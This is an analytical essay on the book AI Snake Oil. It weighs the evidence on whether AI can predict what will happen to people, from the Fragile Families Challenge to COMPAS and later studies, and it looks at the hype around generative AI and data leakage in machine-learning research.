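# The AI Snake Oil thesis: which AI works, which cannot, and how hype misleads

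## What the book argues and how it grew from a 2019 talk

*AI Snake Oil* is a 2024 book about which kinds of artificial intelligence work, which do not, and how an outsider can tell them apart. Its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are computer scientists at Princeton University. Narayanan is a professor and directs the Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was a doctoral student when the book came out. Their central claim is that "AI" is a loose name for technologies with little in common, and that sellers exploit the shared name to make products that do not work seem as credible as those that do. They mostly criticize software that predicts what will become of a person, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again or a student will drop out. They regard chatbots and image generators as useful but oversold. They also think the arguments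 for fearing that AI will cause human extinction are weak.

### The talk

The book began as a talk Narayanan gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2019. *How to recognize AI snake oil* started with a hiring tool then on the market that claimed to assess an applicant's personality and suitability for a job from a 30-second video. Vendors said such tools analyzed body language and speech patterns rather than the candidate's words. Narayanan called the product "essentially an elaborate random number generator" and said companies selling automated hiring tools had together raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

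He presented no test of the tool. He relied on common sense and the agreement he expected from AI experts, and the data in the rest of the talk came from other prediction tasks. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object that the companies have released no verifiable evidence that their products are effective. This is a better argument because it puts the burden of proof on the seller, though it leaves open whether a particular tool does a little better than chance.

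Narayanan hypothesized that personnel departments buy tools sold as predicting job performance because the term "AI" confuses them. Some technologies called AI had made real and much-publicised progress, and companies used the same label for whatever they had to sell. His example of real progress was AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, which most experts would have thought impossible ten years before. He said AlphaGo has nothing in common with the tools sold to personnel departments.

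Narayanan proposed replacing the single label with three classes of application, which differ in what limits their accuracy. One class, perception, covers identifying a song from a clip, matching faces, turning speech into text and reading medical scans. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) are closely related. Progress here was rapid because, he argued, these tasks have a right answer. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so a system with enough examples and computing power can learn the patterns that separate one face from another.

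Automating judgment includes spam filtering, detecting hate speech and copyrighted material, grading essays and recommending content. People have a rough rule for what counts as spam, for example, and engineers train the machine on examples until it approximates that rule. Narayanan argued that such systems were improving but would never be perfect, because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision. Since some error is inevitable, he thought the main question was how to govern them, for instance what recourse to give someone whose post a filter wrongly removes.

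Predicting social outcomes covers who will reoffend, who will do well in a job, where crime will happen, which travellers are terrorist risks and which children are in danger at home. Narayanan called these uses "fundamentally dubious" because nobody can predict the future, which he thought should be obvious.

The classes sort tasks rather than techniques. The same learning method can be used to match faces and to score recidivism risk, but the tasks differ in whether the answer already exists when someone asks for it. A few items fit their class badly. Content recommendation, for example, is listed under judgment, yet a recommendation is a guess about what a person will click on next. In *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), written for teachers, Narayanan and Kapoor ask students whether such guesses also have fundamental limits. Narayanan called the breakdown incomplete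 and crude but useful.

Narayanan's claim about social outcomes was narrower than "fundamentally dubious" suggests. Drawing mainly on a prediction contest called the Fragile Families Challenge and on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, he argued that AI was "not substantially better than manual scoring using just a few features". This allows that both methods may be of some use, and he even recommended manual scoring. Points on a driving licence, for example, are a hand-scored forecast of accident risk. Some studies have found that the risks forecast by such systems roughly match what happens, and any driver can see how they work. Narayanan called his claim falsifiable and promised to change his mind if contrary evidence turned up. Yet on his closing slide he wrote, without qualification, that AI "can't predict social outcomes". Both the narrower claim and this much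 stronger one appear in the book.

### From slides to a book

Narayanan put the slides online on 19 November 2019. *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, a post in the newsletter he writes with Kapoor (then called AI Snake Oil, now AI as Normal Technology), reports that people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times and that his tweets about them drew 2 million views. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, but he held back because he did not think he understood the subject well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think the talk drew this response because many people already suspected that much of the AI around them was fake but lacked the vocabulary or the authority to say so.

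Kapoor became involved through a course on the limits to prediction that Narayanan and the sociologist Matthew Salganik taught in autumn 2020. Its main question was whether everything becomes predictable given enough data. Attempts to forecast social events seemed to hit a ceiling in nearly every area. The one exception was civil war, where a series of papers reported that AI far outperformed older statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor found errors in every paper that claimed an advantage for AI, and once the errors were corrected, the new methods did no better than 20-year-old ones. They concluded that even peer-reviewed claims for AI need checking, which the civil war papers directly support. They also concluded that the limits to prediction must be inherent, because the same few limits kept recurring whatever the method. This second conclusion is a generalization from past failures,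 and much of the book depends on it.

They started writing in mid-2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the post that announced the project discusses crime prediction, hiring and content moderation but not generative AI. According to AI as Normal Technology's *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, they submitted a manuscript in September 2023, received more than 30 pages of comments from six reviewers, and delivered the final version in January 2024. Princeton University Press published the book on 24 September 2024, and it sold about 8,000 copies in roughly its first week.

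In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor keep the talk's idea of classes but change the boundaries. Predicting social outcomes becomes predictive AI, with one chapter on how it goes wrong and another on whether anyone could fix it. Automating judgment is narrowed to content moderation on social media. Perception is now covered in the chapter on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, code or other content, because generative AI developed partly from programs that classify images. That chapter includes a section on how image classification turns into surveillance. The book also has an introduction and chapters on extinction, why myths about AI persist, and what to do next. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2026, called it "two books in one", an exposé of snake oil interwoven with a surprisingly bullish account of generative AI that the title does not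 describe.

### Vehicles, snake oil and three faults

The book introduces the problem it addresses with a comparison, which Spike (2024) reprinted in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*. In an imaginary world, people have only the word "vehicle" for cars, bikes and spacecraft. They argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, with one side thinking of bikes and the other of trucks. When rockets improve, customers call their dealers to ask when the faster vehicles will arrive, and fraudsters do well. Narayanan and Kapoor think people talk about AI the same way. ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants are both called AI, but they differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

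Kapoor added in Princeton Engineering's *‘AI Snake Oil’* that generative AI has improved year after year, while predictive AI rests on decades-old tools. The two categories can overlap, however. A company that asks a chatbot to rank job applicants is using generative technology for prediction, and the book's argument depends on the use, not the technology.

*AI Snake Oil* defines predictive AI in its first chapter as AI that "makes predictions about the future in order to guide decision-making in the present", and its examples include predicting whether a piece of machinery will fail next month. The FAQ restricts the term to decisions about people, based on predictions of what those people will do or what will happen to them. The argument needs the narrower definition, because the difficulty of predicting human behaviour has no bearing on predicting when machinery will fail.

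The term "snake oil" goes back to Clark Stanley, an American salesman. Federal investigators tested his Snake Oil liniment in 1917 and found mineral oil, what seemed to be beef fat, red pepper and turpentine. Narayanan and Kapoor define AI snake oil as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised", so whether a product qualifies depends on what its seller promises. A score that picks up a broad pattern, such as that people with jobs are more likely to repay loans, may be honest if it is described modestly but snake oil if its seller exaggerates what it can do. A test can show that a product fails today, but showing that it cannot ever succeed takes an argument about limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes soften that part of the definition. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, their chapter overview in AI as Normal Technology, describes snake oil as AI that does not "and perhaps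 cannot" work.

Snake oil, meaning AI that does not work, is one of three faults Narayanan and Kapoor find with AI. Besides the video hiring tools, Narayanan gave MIT Sloan the example of software meant to catch students cheating with AI, which often flags the wrong students, especially non-native English speakers. The second fault is hype, when AI works but its promoters oversell it. They call the progress of generative AI "genuine and remarkable" but the products built on it immature, unreliable and prone to misuse. The third is that some AI does harm because it works. Face recognition is the usual example, since every improvement in accuracy helps a government that wants to watch a whole population. In 2019, Narayanan had already predicted that face recognition would keep getting better and gave that as the reason to worry. He now suggests asking of any tool whether it works as claimed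 and whether it could cause harm even if it does.

These faults occur in more than one type of AI. In 2013 the insurer Allstate proposed setting its Maryland prices with a model that produced what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "suckers list" of customers whose rates would rise steeply. People over 62 were heavily overrepresented on the list. Maryland rejected the proposal. The book includes the case among the failures of predictive AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the pricing would probably have raised revenue, so the model might have done what Allstate wanted. They object on moral grounds, and evidence about the model's accuracy would not change that objection.

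### Content moderation

AI already helps decide which posts social media platforms should remove, and Mark Zuckerberg assured the US Congress in 2018 that it would do much more. Narayanan and Kapoor list seven shortcomings. AI misses context. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of AI Snake Oil* includes their case of a father who lost his Google account over photographs of his son's rash that he had taken for a doctor. AI is also weak on culture, and human backup can be thin where the software is weakest. Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar while hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on the platform. Because AI learns from past cases, it struggles with new kinds of speech. People also evade it, as when communities that discuss eating disorders switch to slang. Some of its decisions are matters of life and death. Regulation can push platforms to remove too much. Narayanan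 told Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil: Separating Hype from Reality*, that under US copyright law YouTube became far more responsive to copyright holders than to ordinary users whose legitimate videos it takes down. Finally, somebody has to decide what is allowed. When Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph of the Vietnam War around 2016, its policy staff had already discussed the picture, decided against it and put it in the training material for moderators. Many people, including Narayanan, had assumed that a clumsy classifier had seen only nudity. Better software could ease several of these problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take over much of the grim work that moderators in poor countries now do. But it could not have settled what Facebook should allow, and they want people to keep hearing appeals however accurate the software becomes. The chapter's conclusion that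 AI cannot fix social media therefore depends less on the state of the technology than the rest of the book does.

### The claims at stake

The book's boldest claim is that predictive AI fails today and "will likely never work", because human behaviour is inherently hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor consider generative AI useful to essentially every knowledge worker, but say its makers have released it chaotically and oversold it. They blame hype on companies, researchers and journalists, and the demand for snake oil on "broken institutions" that turn to cheap automation, such as a personnel office swamped by applications. On the risk of extinction, Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes their conclusion that we should be "far more concerned about what people will do with AI" than about what AI will do on its own.

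The authors sometimes make a weaker claim about prediction. Elsewhere in the book they write that predictive AI "often does not work at all", which implies that it sometimes does, and Narayanan told Princeton Engineering that the difficulty of prediction calls for caution but does not mean "we should never use it". Evidence that refutes the strong version might not refute these weaker ones.

### The paperback and the newsletter's new name

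The paperback followed in September 2025 with a new preface and a ten-page epilogue. The eight chapters keep their titles and opening pages in the contents list, *Frontmatter*, so the authors seem to have left the body of the argument unchanged. A reader's posted notes on the edition, *AI_SNAKE_OIL* (2026), quote parts of the preface. In these passages, Narayanan and Kapoor are "cautiously optimistic" about chatbots, the same words they used in 2024, but they say more about their own use of generative AI. They use it heavily, above all for programming, and find it "hard to imagine going back". They also warn that its pitfalls have become harder to avoid as it has grown more capable, since the bugs in AI-written code can be subtle. In its summary of the updated edition, the publisher still promises to expose products that "don't work, and probably never will".

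On 9 September 2025, two weeks before the paperback came out, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*, after an essay they had published that April. They explained that they were turning from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future. They are expanding the essay into a second book, which they plan to publish in 2027. In *at a glance*, on the newsletter's index page, they now describe *AI Snake Oil* as an earlier project about "dubious and harmful AI applications deployed here and now".

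## Can AI predict what will happen to people?

The claim that predictive AI "will likely never work" is about how far anyone can forecast a person's life. The best evidence for it comes from a prediction contest that Narayanan helped design and from studies of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The contest drew on a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They later added home visits, psychological tests and interviews with teachers and the children themselves. In 2017 they had collected the age-15 data but not yet released them, so Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) could run the contest they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave contestants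 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from birth to age nine, together with the age-15 results for half the families. Contestants had to predict six results for the others: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, and whether the family was evicted, the main caregiver was laid off, or the caregiver took part in job training. The final scores came from families whose results no contestant had seen, so a team could not do well by fitting its model to quirks in the results it already had.

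The measure was R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who knows nothing about the individual families and guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means a model predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a negative value means it does worse. Narayanan says most people expect the contest to have produced values between 0.5 and 0.8.

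The best of the 160 valid entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An ordinary regression on four variables picked by an expert did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and a measure at age nine of the outcome itself or something close to it. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also failed on the same families. These were mostly families with unusual results, such as very low grades or an eviction, and they are the ones a social programme would most want to find.

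If 160 teams using different methods make the same mistakes, the methods are probably not at fault. But this doesn't show whether the obstacle is missing information or chance in people's lives. The contest data left out genetics and geography, for example, and included nothing from between ages 9 and 15 about the children whose outcomes the teams had to predict. The book's "never" is a much broader claim than the conclusion of Salganik and colleagues, which they limited to six outcomes, one study and one group of people.

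The six outcomes do not appear to have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, among them the child's height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63). The selected models' median gain in R² over a regression on a single, automatically chosen variable was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06.

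This strongly supports Narayanan's 2019 claim that AI is not substantially better than a hand-scored formula, but the support is not independent, because the study uses the same families (only half of them so far) and Salganik is a coauthor. The study used standard methods, and Cantrell and colleagues leave open whether newer methods or richer data would do better. They cite a comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large government registers did, mostly because the survey included questions about people's plans for children.

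### COMPAS and two facts about a defendant

American courts have used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a formula using only age and number of previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In the figures Narayanan showed at MIT, COMPAS was right 65% of the time and the formula 67%, a difference within the margin of error. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice, working from short descriptions of the defendants, also did about as well as COMPAS.

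Narayanan, like Dressel and Farid, contrasted the formula's two inputs with COMPAS's 137. The vendor, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 measure a defendant's needs. If so, the difference is smaller than it looked. The company also argued that COMPAS's matching the formula's accuracy confirmed that it is valid. COMPAS may be valid, but that is no reason for a court to buy a proprietary product when two facts from the case file give equally accurate predictions.

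### When a correct prediction leads to a bad decision

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that even good predictions would not be enough. In one of its cases, an algorithm that predicted which patients would return to hospital learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. This was true in the records because doctors knew asthma was dangerous and were more likely to put those patients in intensive care, where better treatment kept them from coming back. Suppose a hospital used the score to decide who gets intensive care, and sent an asthma patient to an ordinary ward because the predicted risk was low. The prediction was accurate only because of the treatment the hospital is now withholding, and no test on the old records would have revealed the problem.

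Narayanan is one of the paper's four authors. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that individual on the strength of it, and they raise seven objections:

- A prediction does not say what to do. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring will not change that.
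- The thing predicted is usually a stand-in. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.
- The data may come from somewhere else. In some places that use a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so courts there detain too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
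- Error rates differ between groups, and no technical repair removes the conflict between different definitions of fairness.
- People need a way to contest mistakes, and providing one uses up the savings that justified the system. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had no effective way to challenge it.
- People adapt. A proposed score for allocating kidneys by expected years of life gained would have given patients a reason to let their kidneys fail sooner.

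Wang and colleagues checked eight products against the seven objections and found at least partial evidence in all 56 cases. Partial evidence included research on a similar product and their own reasoning. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven objections is partial. They chose the eight products from 47 candidates for their importance, so applying the findings to the whole category is a hypothesis. Several of the objections apply equally to human beings. A judge who sets bail by instinct also relies on arrest records and doesn't know how the defendant would have behaved under a different decision.

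The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others argued in 2015 that many decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, not what causes rain. Their main example was withholding hip and knee replacements from patients likely to die within a year. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem as simple as the umbrella decision. Using the 2015 paper's own figures, they point out that avoiding 10,512 futile operations would mean postponing 38,533 for people who would have lived, or nearly four for each one avoided. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those patients would lose by waiting, which the forecast does not include. Narayanan, Kapoor, Salganik and some thirty other researchers have since argued, in a working paper on prediction and intervention (Liu, Raji et al., 2025), that such a system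 should be judged as a change of policy, by its effects.

### What a weak prediction is worth

In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, the economist Jason Collins (2026) says he thinks the book undersells prediction. He starts from the contest's better results, with an R² of 0.2. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is the square root of that, about 0.45. If an agency can help 10% of students and wants to reach the neediest 10%, picking at random will find a tenth of them, while picking the 10% whom the model ranks as neediest will find close to 30%.

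The arithmetic holds up. It assumes that predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, and a formula that Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo derived for that case gives 29%. The same formula gives about 18% when R² is 0.05, as it was for the other four outcomes in the contest, and about 16% at the median of 0.03 that Cantrell and colleagues found. (Three of those four outcomes were yes-or-no events, for which, as Collins notes, R² tends to be low even when the ranking is fairly good.)

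The book says the best models in the contest were "only slightly better than a coin flip". Taken literally, this is wrong, because an R² of zero is what guessing the average would score. For an uncommon event like eviction, that is far better than tossing a coin, which would predict eviction for half the families. As a figure of speech, the comparison is fair enough for the outcomes with an R² of 0.05, but not for grades or hardship, where using the model nearly triples the number of needy students found.

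The book also applies the phrase to COMPAS. The relevant measure is pairwise ranking accuracy, usually known as AUC, which is how often the tool gives a higher score to a defendant whom the police later arrested again than to one whom they did not. A coin flip would get 50%. The news organization ProPublica found 64% for COMPAS, and equivant claims about 70%. Collins calls the coin comparison "kind of ridiculous" for a tool that is right about two times in three, and it does understate how well COMPAS ranks defendants. But nobody has shown that 64% is enough to justify keeping a person in jail. In Collins's own example, 29% of the students chosen belong to the neediest tenth, so 71% do not. That hardly matters when the students are chosen for extra tutoring, but it would matter a great deal if the same ranking decided whom to lock up.

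Collins's baseline is random choice, but an agency shopping for software has better options. For the most predictable tenth of outcomes in the 2026 study, the median R² was 0.35 and the median advantage over predicting from one variable was 0.06. Under the bell-curve assumptions, raising R² from 0.29 to 0.35 increases the share of needy people found from about 35% to about 38%. The simple rule therefore delivers most of the benefit Collins describes, and he recommends using a simple rule.

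### Judges against formulas

When a court stops using a mediocre algorithm, it often has to rely on a judge's forecast instead. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past bail cases and simulated the results of letting it decide. They estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. In the 2017 working paper, they suggest that judges err by treating noise as signal.

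The main weakness is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jailed some people for good reasons that never reached the file, such as their conduct in court, the model will underestimate those people's risk. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They could take the people a lenient judge released, let the model choose which of them to jail until it matched a strict judge's rate, and compare the results. This is probably a good solution, but the figures still come from simulating a policy that judges would follow exactly. According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, the missing data may also push decision-makers towards harshness, because they can see when they wrongly released someone but not when they wrongly jailed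 someone. The simulation also treats release and jail as the only choices, although Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple reminders got more defendants to turn up in court.

Research comparing formulas with human judgment mostly favours the formulas. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. In the original experiment, participants learned after every guess whether they were right, which judges seldom do, and nearly half the defendants reoffended. When participants got no feedback and predicted violent crime, where 11% reoffended, their accuracy fell to 60%, while COMPAS scored 89%. A rule that nobody will reoffend would also score 89%, so the gap is better evidence that people overestimate risk than that COMPAS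 is skilful. A fairer test used fuller descriptions of another group of defendants. The half whom participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who went on to reoffend, against 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own regression. The participants were online recruits, not judges, but the findings agree with much of the earlier research.

In a note to his slides that he did not get to in the talk, Narayanan wrote that simple formulas often predict better than experienced experts, because an expert given the same facts twice may give two different answers. So the case against COMPAS does not show that judges should rely on instinct instead.

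### Better forecasts or more places

Even when a forecast is useful, an agency may do more good by spending its money on something else. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare improving predictions with screening more people as ways to find more of those who most need help. They prove that when R², the share of variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, is between 0.15 and 0.85, and the agency can screen no more people than are in need, a small increase in the share of people screened does at least as much good as an equal increase in R². Improving predictions helps most when R² is close to 0 or 1.

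In Collins's example, doubling R² from 0.2 to 0.4, which no team in the contest came near, would raise the share of needy students found from 29% to about 41%. Keeping the weak model and screening 20% of students instead of 10% would raise it to about 47%. Improving the model could still be the better choice, because a caseworker may cost more than a software update. The same pattern appeared in records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers, where the bell-curve assumptions do not hold. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that picking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, so their result does not apply to bail.

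### Attempts with language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried using language models to predict what will happen to people. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as sequences of events in plain language (finished school at 18, married at 26) and trained an existing language model to continue them. The model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, and 52.9% for logistic regression. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost and 8.6% for logistic regression.

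The improvement in timing is large, and it is the closest anyone has come so far to the evidence that Narayanan said in 2019 would change his mind. It falls short for now because some next events are almost automatic, such as the end of military service after its start, and because guessing the next entry in a biography is a different task from predicting which of two similar teenagers will face eviction. The test also didn't include a hand-made formula with a few well-chosen inputs, and his claim depends on that comparison.

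General-purpose chatbot models have done worse on what should be an easier question. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four of them estimated how satisfied people in 64 countries were with their lives at the time, given facts such as income and health. Ordinary regression was more accurate, and the chatbot models made their largest errors on the least satisfied people. A September 2026 test of six newer models, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure*, found that their answers still varied too little from person to person.

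### Three meanings of "cannot work"

If "cannot work" means that predictive AI is inaccurate, the evidence supports the claim for many outcomes in a child's life six years ahead. But it supports "often inaccurate" much better than "never accurate", because height and income are fairly predictable and risk scores for defendants are informative. Sellers can still exaggerate accuracy. The health software company Epic advertised a pairwise ranking accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis detection tool, but an outside study cited by Wang and colleagues measured 0.63.

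The evidence is stronger if the claim means that complex models do no better than a simple rule. The contest, its 484-outcome successor and the COMPAS comparison all support this version. The bail study does not contradict them, because its main comparison is between an algorithm and judges. *LifeSentence* might contradict them if its advantage remains when tested against a good simple formula.

Whether a prediction is good enough to justify a decision depends on the decision. The same ranking of people may be good enough for choosing whom to offer tutoring but not nearly good enough for choosing whom to detain. The evidence supports requiring developers to prove that their systems' predictions justify the decisions, as Wang and colleagues propose, but it does not show that every such system would fail.

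A simple rule has this last problem too, since a two-factor formula for rearrest still predicts arrests rather than crimes. But a defendant can check the sum, and the public can argue about which errors to tolerate. The talk recommended such rules, and the 2023 paper lists simple, interpretable models among its alternatives, along with lotteries among qualified applicants. Collins faults the book for reporting that age and prior offences predict as well as COMPAS but not recommending a free, transparent rule that uses them. The evidence about both judges and algorithms favours his position.

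## Generative AI, hype and the critics from AI ethics

Narayanan and Kapoor think much more highly of chatbots and image generators than of risk scores. Murray reports in *How to spot real value in AI* that Narayanan, in an MIT talk about the book, described using an AI app generator to make a fractions game for his daughter on the spot. They played it for about 15 minutes, and he thought it really helped her. He and Kapoor don't dismiss the underlying technology either. A chatbot produces text by predicting the next word, but they write that training can give it "internal representations of the world", so that it learns the structure of a language without anyone programming the grammar. Edward Ongweso Jr. quotes this passage in The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*.

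Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is that companies train chatbots to sound natural, not to check what they produce. They call the result "automated bullshit", which they define as "speech that is intended to persuade without regard for the truth" (quoted in Boulter, 2026, *Review of AI Snake Oil*). A chatbot presumably has no intent to persuade, but the point about truth holds regardless. At MIT, Narayanan gave the example of AI-generated foraging guides with dangerous advice about which mushrooms are safe to eat. He and Kapoor also object to deepfakes, the vast majority of which are pornography made without the subject's consent, and to the treatment of the people who label training data. These workers often have to look at hateful or violent material for very low pay, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that firms recruit prisoners and people in refugee camps for this work.

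### Which complaints have aged

Of the critics' complaints, the one about accuracy is now the most outdated. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists, with answers that were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert would need up to about a day for a typical one, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code but received no human hints, got 49 right at an average cost of about $2.30 each. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Its one failure was on a problem that required finding a differential equation to fit a given curve, which none of the other four models solved either.

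In Boulter's summary of the book, much of what a chatbot appears to know is regurgitated internet text. The physics results partly fit this description. Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems with web search switched off, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. But the answers were not in that literature, so a model had to adapt a known method to a new case and complete a long calculation without error.

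Weaker models did make the kind of mistake the book describes. One problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged. With web search, Gemini solved 34 of the 50 problems and GLM solved 21. Whether "unreliable" is a fair description now depends heavily on the model.

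All 50 problems had checkable answers, and the researchers describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems. They ran each model only once under each condition. In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, current agents have poor taste in choosing problems and seldom switch to an easier, equally interesting question when the original is too hard. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Narayanan's remark at MIT that products built on AI agents were "pretty much dead on arrival". He was talking about online shopping and navigating websites, which the physicists did not test, but his reason was that agents were not reliable enough.

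His complaint about overselling has held up better. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 100,000 software developers. Developers who used tools that complete code as they type increased their coding activity by 40%. The increase rose to 140% when they added agents that write code alongside them, and to 180% when they also added agents that work unsupervised. Yet developers using AI started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. New apps have multiplied in the app stores since early 2025, but downloads and reviews have not risen to match.

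A 30% rise in releases is large by the standards of most office technology. Downloads are also a harsh measure, because people have limited time for new apps, however good they are. The researchers attribute the gap to the work people still have to do reviewing, testing and polishing what AI writes, and they expect better AI to remove some of these bottlenecks. For now, someone who sells a coding tool on how much code it produces is exaggerating the value of a tool that works, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI hype rather than snake oil.

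Better models do not help the women depicted in deepfake pornography, and the apps that make it become more harmful as the images become more convincing. A model can also be accurate whether or not the people who labelled its data earned a decent wage. Collins notes that the book treats such harms as engineering or policy problems that have solutions, such as labour regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest a new labour movement like the one that arose in the factories of the Industrial Revolution. The New Republic's review points out that this is little help to refugees, or to workers in countries where organizing is illegal.

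Boulter thinks the book leaves out a more important harm, which is that AI discourages people, especially the young, from doing the slow, unstructured thinking they need to deal with the problems it causes. He offers no evidence that this is happening. But such a harm would grow as chatbots improved, because people have less reason to work something out for themselves when the chatbot is usually right.

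### Who makes the hype

Narayanan and Kapoor blame many groups for hype. Companies have little incentive to let outsiders examine their products. When the public doesn't understand a product, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "it's usually because the company has closed it off to scrutiny". Researchers and funders reinforce each other's enthusiasm, as money goes to whichever method is popular and peer reviewers discourage work on anything else. News organizations short of money and staff repeat what the industry tells them because it brings clicks. Public figures lend the hype their authority. Boulter's example is *The Age of AI* (2021), in which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher speculate that AI may explore "aspects of reality we have never known". Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings of extinction also add to the hype, because they make the technology seem all-powerful.

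They also describe a cycle in which hype brings in investment but also raises expectations, and funding collapses when the products disappoint. This happened to early neural networks in the 1970s, after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert and a report for the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill. It happened again to rule-based "expert systems" at the end of the 1980s.

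### Data leakage and the civil war papers

Their best-documented criticism of researchers concerns data leakage, which makes a predictive model look better than it is. A fair test uses cases the model has not seen. Leakage happens when information about the answers reaches the model anyway, or when the test cases differ from those the researchers are making claims about. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, compares leakage to giving away the answers before an exam. In one medical study, the data used to predict whether patients had high blood pressure included whether they took drugs for it.

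The course on the limits to prediction had led Kapoor and Narayanan to papers claiming that AI was far better than older methods at predicting civil wars. They checked these claims in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). A search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and only those four had leakage. All four appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

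In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values with estimates based on the training and test data together, so information leaked between the two. In two others, researchers wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. In the fourth, the model's variables included proxies for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the models, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers. In the remaining one, which had reused a filled-in dataset, the complex model's lead in pairwise ranking accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The errors were in the code, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

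Some of the other papers had too little data to support firm conclusions. One tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. It reported a ranking accuracy of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

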